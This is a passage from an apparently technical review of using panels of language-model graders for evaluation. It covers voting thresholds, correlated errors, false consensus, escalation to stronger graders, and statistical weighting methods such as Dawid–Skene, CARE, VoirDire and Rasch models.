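Verga and colleagues' panel of three small models beat GPT-4, while Kohli's panel of nine barely matched its best member or lost to it. These findings are compatible because the first compares a panel with a model outside it, and the second compares a panel with its own best member. On Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, which was clearly better than its members' average of 67.5% but no better than its best member, Qwen3-32B. Shu's panel also beat its members' average, which was 73.7% of solutions, but not its best member.

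For scores, a simple identity explains why this happens. If a panel's mean score for an item is x̄ and the reference score is y, then

(x̄ − y)² = average of (each score − y)² − average of (each score − x̄)²

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the graders' average squared error. Suppose the reference score is 3 and three graders give 3, 4 and 5. Their squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, which average 1.67. The mean score, 4, has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the average but higher than the first grader's. If all three make the same error, the last term is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

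A majority vote usually removes some individual graders' mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Several weaker graders can outvote the best one, and this happens more often when their errors are correlated.

As in Verga and colleagues' study, the best grader changed from one test set to another. Qwen3-32B was best in Kohli's main test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. An evaluator without labels can't identify the best grader, but using a panel at least protects against choosing the worst, which was right on only 64.4% of the main test's items.

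How a study counts ties can also change whether a panel appears more accurate than a single grader. Shang and colleagues report that their panel of five was right 76.5% of the time and that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single grader, was right 74.1% of the time. The panel's figure leaves out 17 ties among the 243 items. On the 226 items where the panel reached a verdict, Gemini was right about 74.8% of the time, so the panel's lead was four items. Over all 243 items, the panel gave a correct verdict on only 71.2%, which is lower than Gemini's 74.1%.

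Rao and Callison-Burch found no clear advantage for panels either. They took the median of several graders' verdicts under four conditions, including higher reasoning effort and more expensive models. The median was not significantly more accurate than the best grader in the group under any condition.

A panel also gains little when its members share a preference that people don't have. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict where people would prefer an advertisement to appear in a chatbot's answer, given two positions and the option of a tie. Each model was right 44% to 50% of the time. A majority vote of all eight was significantly less accurate than Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from the same benchmark. The fine-tuned model was right 50.5% of the time when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label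 and 55.8% when it didn't.

The average kappa between models was only about 0.4, so this was not a case of strong agreement hiding error. On average, the models also changed their answer in 31% of cases when the two versions swapped places. But seven of the eight models favoured putting the advertisement at the end of the answer, with or without the label. People liked the end best only with the label, and without it they preferred a position late in the answer itself. Voting can reduce the effect of the order in which the versions appear, but it can't correct a preference that nearly every model has. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on human choices, so its lead shows the value of such data more than a weakness of voting.

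### Detecting false consensus

Many evaluators send an item to a person or a stronger grader when the panel disagrees. A common measure of disagreement is vote entropy. If a share p of the graders pass an item, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when the panel splits evenly, 0.92 for a vote of two to one, and 0 when the vote is unanimous. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that H is 0 whether the graders are all correct or all wrong. Sending only disagreements for review therefore never catches a unanimous mistake.

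In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how common such mistakes are. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small open models judged 300 false statements of each kind without looking anything up. The average error correlation was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for swapped names. These figures cover only false statements, so the kind of leniency that links A and D would not have produced them on its own.

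Their second measure, false-consensus lift, divides the share of false statements that all the graders pass by the share expected if their errors were independent. For A, B and C, the expected share is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.5%. For A, B and D it is 5%, so the more lenient panel would unanimously pass more false statements even if both panels had a lift of 1.

To exclude statements that were too hard, Zhou and Lin calculated the lift on those that GPT-4o could recognise as false. All three graders passed 15.9% of the changed numbers, 3.1 times the expected share. They passed only 3.1% of the swapped names, but this was 18 times the expected share. The lift can be very large when the expected share is close to zero, so it needs to be read alongside the raw rate. In a third group of false statements, it was nearly 55 because of a single unanimous mistake among 296 statements.

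The most effective remedy was to give the graders evidence. When the same three models judged the statements beside a trusted reference text, they no longer passed any false statement unanimously. Zhou and Lin compared several ways of deciding which statements to check like this. The results for changed numbers were:

| Which statements the panel checks against a reference | False statements accepted | True statements accepted |
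|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Those on which the graders disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Those that a majority passes | 0% | 58.1% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Checking the disagreements saved many true statements from being failed, but it did not catch any of the false statements that all the graders had passed. Checking every statement the majority passed removed the false passes, but true statements the majority had rejected stayed rejected. The better choice depends on how harmful a false pass is compared with a wrongful fail.

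The zeros are a best case because the reference texts directly contradicted the altered statements. On scientific claims, Zhou and Lin also tried references found by a simple keyword search. When they checked the claims the majority had passed against these references, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to around 30%. References can make grading worse when the fault lies in the statement's own logic. With self-contradictory statements, the panel accepted 1.3% of the false ones without a reference and 13.8% when it checked every statement against one.

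Larger models didn't solve the problem. Of 190 false scientific claims, the panel of small models unanimously passed 10, and a panel of larger models, two of them with about 70 billion parameters, unanimously passed 21.

Zhou and Lin propose measuring a panel's error correlation and lift on a calibration set and checking its passes only if both are high. This test helps decide whether to check a panel, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. It also gives no guarantee for a panel below the thresholds, and a panel that looks safe on one kind of false statement may fail on another.

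Ba and colleagues try to find individual mistakes without reference labels. Their risk score uses the probabilities behind each verdict. It rises when the panel's overall preference is uncertain, when a grader's confidence doesn't match what the other graders' answers would predict, or when swapping the order of two answers or changing the rubric shifts the verdicts. In one comparison of two chatbot answers, every grader chose the same wrong answer, but the item received a high risk score because their preferences were unusually sensitive to such changes.

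Ba and colleagues tested the risk score on items where all the graders had voted the same way, so vote counts could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. When a wrong panel verdict was paired with a right one, the wrong one had the higher risk score 69% of the time. The figure was 62% for the graders' average confidence alone and 50%, or chance, for vote entropy. The score can therefore help to decide which unanimous verdicts to review first, but a mistake that all the graders make confidently, whatever the prompt or the order of the answers, will still get a low risk score.

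## When should a panel require more or less than a majority?

A panel should require more than a majority when most items are bad or a false pass does much more harm than a false fail. It should require less in the opposite cases. If 60% of items are acceptable, graders A, B and C, again with independent errors, judge 92.8% of items correctly by majority vote and 76.8% by unanimity. If only 20% are acceptable and the graders' error rates stay the same, they judge 89.3% correctly by majority vote and 91.9% by unanimity.

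Requiring two passes and requiring three give different verdicts only on items that exactly two graders pass. In a set of 1,000 items, 600 of them acceptable, about 207 of the items with exactly two passes are acceptable and 48 are not, so requiring a third pass fails far more good work than bad. If only 200 of the 1,000 are acceptable, the numbers are 69 and 96, and requiring a third pass helps because it fails more bad work than good.

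Costs can tip the choice in the same way. Suppose that 60% of the items are acceptable but a false pass does five times as much harm as a false fail. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 items, counting each false fail as 1:

| Rule | 60% acceptable, equal costs | 20% acceptable, equal costs | 60% acceptable, a false pass costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 232 | 81 | 240 |
| Majority | 72 | 107 | 272 |
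| Any one passes | 248 | 496 | 1,240 |

In the last column, where a false pass counts five times as much as a false fail, the majority rule produces 22 false fails and 50 false passes, for a weighted total of 22 + 250 = 272. Unanimity produces 230 false fails but only 2 false passes, so its total is lower, at 230 + 10 = 240, despite over three times as many mistakes. The two rules tie when a false pass counts 4.3 times as much as a false fail. The any-one-passes rule has the lowest total once a false fail counts about nine times as much as a false pass.

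Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the base rate and the costs in one number, κ (not to be confused with Cohen's kappa):

κ = (share unacceptable × cost of a false pass) / (share acceptable × cost of a false fail)

The loss to minimise is then

loss = (1 − true-pass rate) + κ × false-pass rate

For A, B and C, the any-one-passes rule has the lowest loss when κ is below 0.07, the majority rule when κ is between 0.07 and 2.88, and unanimity when κ is above 2.88. The three columns of the table correspond to κ values of 0.67, 4 and 3.33. An evaluator who knows κ only roughly can often still choose a rule, because the majority is best over a wide range.

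### Screening by committee

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, comparing two ways of arranging fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, two screeners must both accept a project, while in a polyarchy a project rejected by one screener can go to another, so one acceptance is enough. If each screener accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. It compares better with a hierarchy as the quality of the projects rises.

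With LLM graders, these arrangements are unanimity and the any-one-passes rule, applied one grader at a time. This saves money because grading can stop once the outcome is settled. Under unanimity, running C first, then B, then A takes an average of 1.8 verdicts per item instead of three, because C alone fails 56% of the items. Running A first and C last takes 2.4. The order doesn't change the final verdicts.

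*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to any k-of-n rule, assuming equally skilled members who err independently. If κ is above 1 and each member wrongly accepts bad projects more often than it wrongly rejects good ones, the best k is no lower than a majority. If both conditions are reversed, the best k is no higher than a majority. If only one is reversed, the best k depends on the specific values of κ and the error rates. A simple majority is best when κ is 1 and the two error rates are equal.

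If five graders err independently and all have B's error rates, each pass multiplies the odds that an item is acceptable by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, and each fail divides them by 0.80/0.10 = 8. The panel should pass an item if the product of these factors is at least κ. The product is 4.5³/8² = 1.4 for three passes and two fails, and 4.5⁴/8 = 51 for four passes and one fail. Three of five is therefore the best rule when κ is 0.67, four of five is best when κ is 4, and unanimity is best only when κ is above 51. The best threshold can lie between a majority and unanimity, as did the four-vote veto that Jain and colleagues used. Sah and Stiglitz also show that the best k rises as a panel grows, but by less than the number of members added.

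### What shared errors do to each rule

Li and Hai extend the model to graders that share errors. Each grader gives each item an inner score, which one can think of as how suspicious the item looks:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is the same for every grader, and ε differs for each. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A grader passes the item if the score is below its cutoff. The latent correlation ρ measures how much of the score the graders share, and it can differ between acceptable and unacceptable items. ρ is higher than φ, the correlation between the graders' errors. For graders that are right 80% of the time on a given kind of item, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to a φ of about 0.35.

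Suppose three graders each pass 80% of the acceptable items and 20% of the unacceptable ones. Under this model, the three voting rules give:

| Rule | False-pass rate, independent | False-pass rate, ρ = 0.58 | True-pass rate, independent | True-pass rate, ρ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 6.1% | 51.2% | 62.9% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 16.8% | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Any one passes | 48.8% | 37.1% | 99.2% | 93.9% |

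Unanimity keeps bad work out because any one grader that spots a problem can block it. But a bad item with a low W looks fine to all three graders, so the share of bad items that pass is nearly eight times as high as with independent errors. The any-one-passes rule protects good work because any one grader can pass it, and it loses much of that protection when a good item looks bad to all three. Compared with independent errors, though, unanimity fails fewer good items and the any-one-passes rule passes fewer bad ones, while majority voting fails more good items and passes more bad ones. If ρ were 1, all three rules would give the same rates as a single grader, 20% and 80%.

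Shared errors can therefore change which rule is best. In this example, the majority rule has the lowest loss for κ between 0.25 and 4 if errors are independent, but only between about 0.53 and 1.9 if ρ is 0.58. The range narrows because a 2–1 vote is weaker evidence when the two graders who agree may have made the same mistake.

If graders share errors more on bad items than on good ones, a unanimous pass can become weaker evidence of quality. Li and Hai give an example with nine graders in which a 9–0 vote is weaker evidence than an 8–1 vote, because when most of the graders wrongly pass a bad item, all of them tend to pass it.

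Adding graders averages out the individual part of the score, ε, but leaves W untouched. For an endlessly large panel that decides by majority, the error rate on a given kind of item approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each grader's probability of being right, which must be above one half. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 0.80, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. Dividing by √0.58, or 0.76, gives 1.105, and 13.5% of the curve lies below −1.105. A panel of unlimited size would therefore be wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 20% for one grader and 16.8% for three.

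This error floor is the counterpart of the limit on effective votes. The formula assumes that all graders are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, so it is only a guide for a real panel. Li and Hai prove that when ρ is above zero for both good and bad items, no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate the error.

### A test with 28 models

Li and Hai tested the theory with 28 models on four tasks with known answers. The models judged 400 factual claims against evidence, 400 maths solutions (half with a planted arithmetic error), 357 short programs (157 altered so that they failed a test) and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Twenty of the models were open, with up to 35 billion parameters, and the other eight, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran on their providers' servers. Each model judged every item four times, once with randomness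 off and three times with it on, which produced 174,384 votes.

Open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, but the correlation for individual pairs ranged from about 0.24 at the 5th percentile to 0.85 at the 95th. If each grader were right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many graders would still make 21% as many errors as a single grader at the low end of that range and 90% as many at the high end. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three runs gained almost nothing.

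The researchers then used half of the items to choose a threshold for each panel and the other half to measure its loss. They repeated this with κ set to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. They multiplied the loss by 100, so a perfect panel would score 0 and one that failed everything would score 100.

| How the panel's threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
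| Lowest expected loss, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Accounting for κ and the graders' error rates produced 82% of the improvement. Modelling the correlations added 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so the small average gain suggests that their thresholds often had similar losses.

The total gain of 15.7% depends on the mix of κ values, which the researchers weighted equally. An evaluator whose κ is close to 1 would probably gain less. The gain also depends on the panel. It was about 20% for panels that included different models but only 2% for panels of repeated runs of one model, where every threshold gives nearly the same verdicts.

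Enlarging the panel did not remove the need to choose a good threshold. When random panels grew from 3 models to 25, the loss fell by 5 to 7 points on three of the tasks. On the maths task, where many of the small models did little better than guess, the loss rose from 89.5 to 92.1.

The correlation estimates are the weakest part of the method. Li and Hai had to adjust 77% of the panels' correlation tables to make them mathematically consistent, and they couldn't estimate the correlation for graders that passed or failed nearly everything. The held-out items also came from the same four benchmarks as the items used to choose the thresholds. An evaluator with few labelled items would do better using them to estimate the base rate and each grader's error rates, which provide most of the benefit.

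Correlations can also change with the prompt. The models in the main test answered with one word. When eleven of the open models reasoned first, their correlation on false claims in the fact-checking task fell by 0.19. For the eight server-based models, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether correlation rose or fell. Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect on Kohli's nine models, leaving them with fewer effective votes.

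### Unanimous panels for database queries

Ullah and Serwadda's study, in which six open models judged their own and one another's database queries, shows how much shared errors weaken a unanimity rule. If graders each passed 60% of wrong queries and erred independently, a panel of two would pass 36% of them and a panel of three would pass 22%. The best real pairs and triples passed almost all the correct queries but also, judging by their discrimination, more than half of the wrong ones. Larger panels passed fewer wrong queries but failed more correct ones, up to the panel of all six models.

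Ullah and Serwadda argue for unanimity partly because a majority can amplify a bias that its members share. The three-grader example above gives this some support, since correlated errors widened the range of κ in which unanimity was best. But shared errors also affect unanimous panels, and their study didn't test majority voting or any other threshold. The base rate matters too. Five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost all of the prompts, so most of the 492 queries were good. If 90% of the items were acceptable, unanimity would beat the majority for A, B and C only if a false pass were more than 26 times as harmful as a false fail. For database queries, a false pass might well be that much worse.

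The results also varied with the model that wrote the query, even with five graders. As a sole grader, gpt-oss:120b had a discrimination above 0.8 on queries from codellama:34b and just under 0.8 on those from codegemma:7b, but just under 0.4 across all queries. The weakest single grader had a discrimination close to or below zero for almost every writer. Codellama:34b also had a discrimination of about zero on its own queries, whereas panels with a strong model often did very well on those queries, in some cases with a discrimination close to 1.

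Ullah and Serwadda conclude that a team that relies on one model for its queries should test the panel on that model's output. This is sensible, but their figures for each model are uncertain because each wrote only 82 queries. The strongest models got nearly all of theirs right, so the false-pass rates for those models are based on a handful of wrong queries. A team would need to collect more failures from its chosen model before it could compare panels.

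### When a majority outvotes a correct doubt

A panel can use a different threshold for each possible verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, three graders decided whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The dataset's label was "conflicting", yet the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

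The panel wrongly picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Since the majority had outvoted a lone dissenter in almost half of these cases, *Cherry-pick Override* also tested a conflict-if-any rule, which returns "conflicting" as soon as one grader does:

| Result | Majority | Conflict-if-any |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims labelled "conflicting" | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Conflicting claims on which the panel picked a side | 18.7% | 10.0% |
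| One-sided claims judged correctly | 78% | 67% |

The new rule recognised 18 more of the 150 conflicting claims but got 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims wrong. This looks like a fair trade only because the study deliberately included many conflicting claims. In the dataset's development set, 38 of 500 claims were conflicting and 427 were one-sided. At the same rates, the rule would recognise about 5 more conflicts there and misjudge about 47 more one-sided claims. It would be worth using only if missing a conflict did roughly ten times as much harm as misjudging a one-sided claim.

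The panel's confidence did little to show which verdicts were wrong. It averaged 0.90 when the panel picked a side incorrectly and 0.93 when it did so correctly, and 24 of the 28 wrong verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.85. The "conflicting" labels are also uncertain, because no one has independently checked them.

### Sending doubtful items to a stronger grader or a person

An evaluator can send close votes to a person instead of settling them all by rule. Suppose A, B and C pass an item on a 3–0 vote, fail it if it gets at most one pass, and send it to a person if it gets exactly two. On the set with 600 acceptable items, the person would review 255 of the 1,000 items. If the person were always right, wrong verdicts would drop from 72 under majority voting to 24. Reviewing the items with one pass as well would raise the workload to 475 items and leave two or three errors. Correlated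 graders would leave more errors, because more of their mistakes are unanimous.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version called cascaded selective evaluation, which comes with a statistical guarantee. A cheap model first picks the better of two answers. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and an accepted risk of missing it, such as 10%.

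The method chooses the thresholds using a calibration set of human preferences. For a single grader, it starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the grader disagrees with people on the items above it. It then calculates the highest disagreement rate plausible given that count, and lowers the threshold step by step while this upper bound stays within the target. For example, 30 disagreements on 300 items is a rate of 10%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 12.6%. The threshold would be acceptable for a target of 85% agreement but not for 90%.

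Jung and colleagues measured each model's confidence by prompting it several times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaging the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

In tests on Chatbot Arena comparisons, with 500 calibration items and a target of 85% agreement, the cascade met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as guaranteed. GPT-4 Turbo met the target in only 54.4% of splits when its threshold was set by the observed agreement rate alone, with no margin for chance. The cascade gave verdicts on 63.2% of the items. GPT-4 Turbo supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts, and Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 supplied the rest.

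The guarantee covers average agreement on the items that get a verdict, so it doesn't limit false passes and false fails separately. In pass/fail grading, a grader that passed everything could meet a 90% target on a set where 95% of the items were acceptable. People agreed with one another less on the items without a verdict (0.815, compared with 0.902 on the others), so a result based only on the judged items may not hold for the whole set. The guarantee also requires the calibration items to come from the same source as the items to be judged. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but a larger change could make it fail.

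Later work follows the same approach. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among accepted comparisons, and warns that a preference for the first or second answer can make a grader confident and wrong. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain grader searches the web for evidence, judges again, and flags the item for human review only if still uncertain.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with more recent models. Jev, the classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, judged pairs of answers and passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold fixed in advance, it escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two new, harder sets, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but escalated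 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

With about 100 labelled items, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points, while choosing it by a cautious lower bound cut that risk to about 5%. Neither method helps when the first grader is confidently wrong. Jev's confidence was less useful for spotting its errors when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. On long prose without a reference answer, every language model in the study was confident but did little better than chance, so escalating to a stronger model would not have helped.

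## Can weights or statistical models get more out of the same votes?

Weights can make a panel more accurate when its graders differ widely in reliability, or when one grader's pass is much stronger evidence than another's. They help far less when the graders make the same mistakes, because most methods that set weights without labeled data treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### The best weights for independent graders

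If graders err independently and the evaluator knows their error rates, the best method updates the odds that an item is acceptable with each verdict, as in the earlier example of five graders with B's error rates. With a base rate of 60%, the starting odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and each verdict multiplies them by its probability on an acceptable item divided by its probability on an unacceptable one. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so every verdict gets a weight:

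weight of a pass = log(true-pass rate / false-pass rate)

weight of a fail = log[(1 − true-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate)]

The panel should pass an item if the sum of all the weights and the logarithm of the starting odds is above zero. If a false pass does five times as much harm as a false fail, the total must be above log 5, or 1.61.

The weights are simplest for a grader that is right with the same probability p on acceptable and unacceptable items. Its pass adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the total, and its fail subtracts the same amount. Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in 1982. A grader that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, while one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If two of the weaker graders join the strong one, their combined weight is only 0.81, so the weighted panel always follows the strong grader and is right 95% of the time. An equal vote among the three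 would be right 81.6% of the time.

A grader that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so a pass from it counts against the item. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a grader that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, if the evaluator knows to reverse its verdicts.

Most graders have different error rates on good and bad items, so their passes and fails need separate weights. These are the weights for the three graders in the running example:

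| Grader | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | +0.67 | −3.22 |
| B | +1.50 | −2.08 |
| C (strict) | +2.64 | −1.15 |

A lenient grader's fail and a strict grader's pass are the most informative verdicts. Grader A, which is lenient, fails only 2% of acceptable items, so its fail is strong evidence that an item is unacceptable. Its pass is weak evidence of quality because it also passes half of the unacceptable items.

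With A, B and C on the panel and a base rate of 60%, the best rule is an ordinary majority vote, because any two passes outweigh the remaining fail. The weights do matter if the lenient grader D replaces C. Suppose A and D pass an item and B fails it. The total is 0.41 + 0.67 + 0.67 − 2.08 = −0.33, so the panel should reject the item despite the majority. Of 1,000 items, about 138 get these verdicts, and 80 of those are unacceptable. The weighted rule also rejects items that B passes but A or D fails, so it accepts only items that all three graders pass. It is right on 89.9% of the items, compared with 85.7% for majority vote.

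Nitzan and Paroush's symmetric weights would not have produced this gain. A and D are each right on 78.8% of the items, so each gets a weight of 1.31. Together they outweigh B, whose weight is 1.82, so the symmetric rule gives the same verdicts as a majority vote.

The best rule also depends on the base rate. If 90% of the items were acceptable, the starting odds would be 9 to 1, and majority vote would be the best rule for A, D and B with the same weights. An evaluator who reuses weights on another set of items therefore needs to update the starting odds first.

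When graders share errors, adding up their weights counts the same mistake several times. The combined verdict may still be right, but its estimated probability will be too high. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used log-odds weights to combine nine small models' answers to exam-style questions. The combined answer had an average estimated probability of 99.1%, but it was right only 76.9% of the time.

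### Estimating error rates without labels

Dawid and Skene, two statisticians, published a way to estimate error rates from the verdicts alone in 1979. For pass/fail verdicts, it works like this:

1. Guess each item's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the base rate and each grader's true-pass and false-pass rates.
3. Turn those rates into weights, and calculate the probability that each item is acceptable.
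4. Go back to step 2, counting an item with a probability of 0.9 as nine tenths acceptable and one tenth unacceptable. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM. When there are more than two labels, each grader gets a full error table, which lists how often it gives each label to items with each true label.

On the running example's 1,000 items, the majority of A, B and C passes 628. If these majority labels are treated as true, the graders' false-pass rates are 0.46, 0.11 and 0.02. All three figures are too low, because each grader's own votes helped determine the labels used to assess it. The next round gives 0.47, 0.15 and 0.04, and further rounds approach the true rates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05.

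Three independent graders provide just enough information for this to work. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, and because the shares of those patterns add up to 1, seven of the shares give the evaluator separate information. There are seven unknowns to estimate: the base rate and each grader's two error rates. Two graders would give only three such shares for five unknowns.

Even with three graders, the statistical model fits the verdicts equally well if "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are swapped throughout, so the evaluator must assume that the graders are generally better than chance. Rozza and colleagues prove that this assumption is unnecessary when a question has at least three possible answers and each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong ones, but their proof doesn't cover pass/fail verdicts.

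Dawid–Skene fails when graders share leniency because it assumes that graders err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose D gives the same verdict as A on every item, while B still errs independently. Both lenient graders then pass the same 788 items, including 200 bad ones. These verdicts perfectly fit a model in which A and D never make mistakes and the base rate is 78.8%. In that model, B's true-pass rate appears to be 0.72 instead of 0.90, so the panel's most accurate grader looks too strict. The final labels are A's verdicts, which are right on 78.8% of the items, compared with 86% for B alone.

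Tests on real panels show both large gains and large losses. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid–Skene on six sets of verdicts from small open models. It was more accurate than a majority vote on three of them, by up to 10.5 percentage points, but on two sets of comparisons between chatbot answers it reduced accuracy from about 70% to 55%. The comparison doesn't explain the drop, and an evaluator without labels would have had no way to notice it.

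### Separating quality from shared preferences

If every grader prefers long answers, their scores rise and fall together for two reasons, quality and length. Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, tries to separate such influences without ground-truth labels. It measures how the graders' scores vary together, then splits the result into links between particular graders and patterns across the whole panel. It treats the strongest panel-wide pattern as quality and weights the graders by how closely they follow it. A second version, for verdicts and other discrete labels, sorts the graders into three groups that seem independent once the hidden influences are fixed, and estimates those influences from how the groups' verdicts coincide.

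CARE had the smallest average error on all six sets of scores in the paper. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one set. A plain average of the scores was already much better than a majority vote there, and CARE's error was 9.2% lower than the plain average's. On verdicts and preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six sets, but the best version varied. On one set, the version for discrete labels was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote and 54.3% for the other version. The other version did better than the discrete-label version on two sets.

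CARE can also reject some wrong answers that most of a panel passes. Zhao and colleagues gave the graders responses containing only a phrase such as "Thought process:" instead of an answer. Majority vote passed 67.4% of these, and CARE passed none. When the phrase was about solving the problem step by step, majority vote passed 57.1% and CARE still passed 39.2%. Every response in this test was wrong, so the results don't show how many correct answers CARE would have rejected.

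The weak point of the method is the assumption that the strongest pattern is quality. Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that scores alone can't always settle this. They describe the graders' scores for an item as

x = uq + vc

where q is the item's quality, c is something irrelevant such as length, and u and v describe how strongly each grader responds to them. If q and c are independent, follow the same bell curve and move the scores equally, then exchanging their roles produces exactly the same distribution of scores. More unlabelled items would not help. CARE avoids this tie by assuming that one influence is stronger than the other, but if length moves the scores more than quality does, CARE will reward length.

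VoirDire looks for irrelevant influences on scores by rewriting the answers. A program or a language model changes an answer's formatting or length but keeps its content, and the same graders score both versions. The quality should be the same, so any consistent difference in scores reveals a preference that the graders share. VoirDire reduces the part of the scores that responds to such rewrites, then chooses weights that keep the differences between items large and the sensitivity to rewrites small.

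With 32 rewritten answers for each kind of change, VoirDire reduced the error on six sets of scores by 7.4% on average compared with the best existing method on each set. On six sets of verdicts and preferences, it raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, the same figure as CARE's, but measured against CARE itself. CARE was slightly more accurate on one set of verdicts about toxic comments.

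Some of VoirDire's advantage may come from labels. The rewrites can be made without labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled items to choose which kinds of rewrite to include and to tune two settings. CARE was designed to work without any labels. VoirDire also depends on the rewrites leaving quality unchanged. If a shorter version omits a useful point, a good grader should lower its score, and VoirDire would wrongly treat the lower score as bias.

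### Separating quality from strictness

The many-facet Rasch model, the kind that Sachdeva and Boudol fitted to hate speech ratings, estimates each grader's severity together with the quality of the items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it for summaries rated from 1 to 5 on several qualities:

log(probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

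Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is how hard it is to earn high marks on the criterion being rated, and τ is the size of the step from c to c + 1. For a single pass/fail question, the log-odds of passing reduce to quality minus severity. If one grader passes an item half the time, a grader one unit more severe passes it 27% of the time.

The model helps most when different graders score different items. Suppose a lenient grader gives one essay 620 points and a strict grader gives another 480, and their averages on a shared batch of essays are 650 and 450. The first essay is 30 points below the lenient grader's average and the second is 30 points above the strict grader's, so the second is probably better despite its lower score. Without shared essays, or a chain of other graders linking the two, the model couldn't tell a strict grader from one that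 had received worse essays.

In the hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used, 11,143 people each labelled only some of the 50,070 comments. The original scale relied on 70 reference comments with more than 200 sets of ratings each, so people who had otherwise rated different comments could be compared.

When every grader scores every item, correcting for severity doesn't change the order of the items. A strict grader lowers every item's score alike, and the Rasch model ranks items by their total scores. With pass/fail verdicts, the total is the number of passes, so the model can't separate good items from bad ones any better than a k-of-n rule can. Cong and colleagues had 17 models score all of the same 1,600 summaries, so the severity term couldn't have reordered them. They used it instead to study the differences in scores that strictness didn't explain.

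Substantial disagreement remained. Quality estimates from the language models and from people had a rank correlation of only 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues used only the larger models and the human experts. Even then, the ratings that the statistical model fitted worst were mostly different for language models and for people. A single severity figure also can't describe graders like those in Sunkavalli's study, which marked weak essays too high and strong essays too low.

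Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, adds a measure of reliability. The method gives the probability that a grader awards a score of at least k as

σ(αθ − βₖ)

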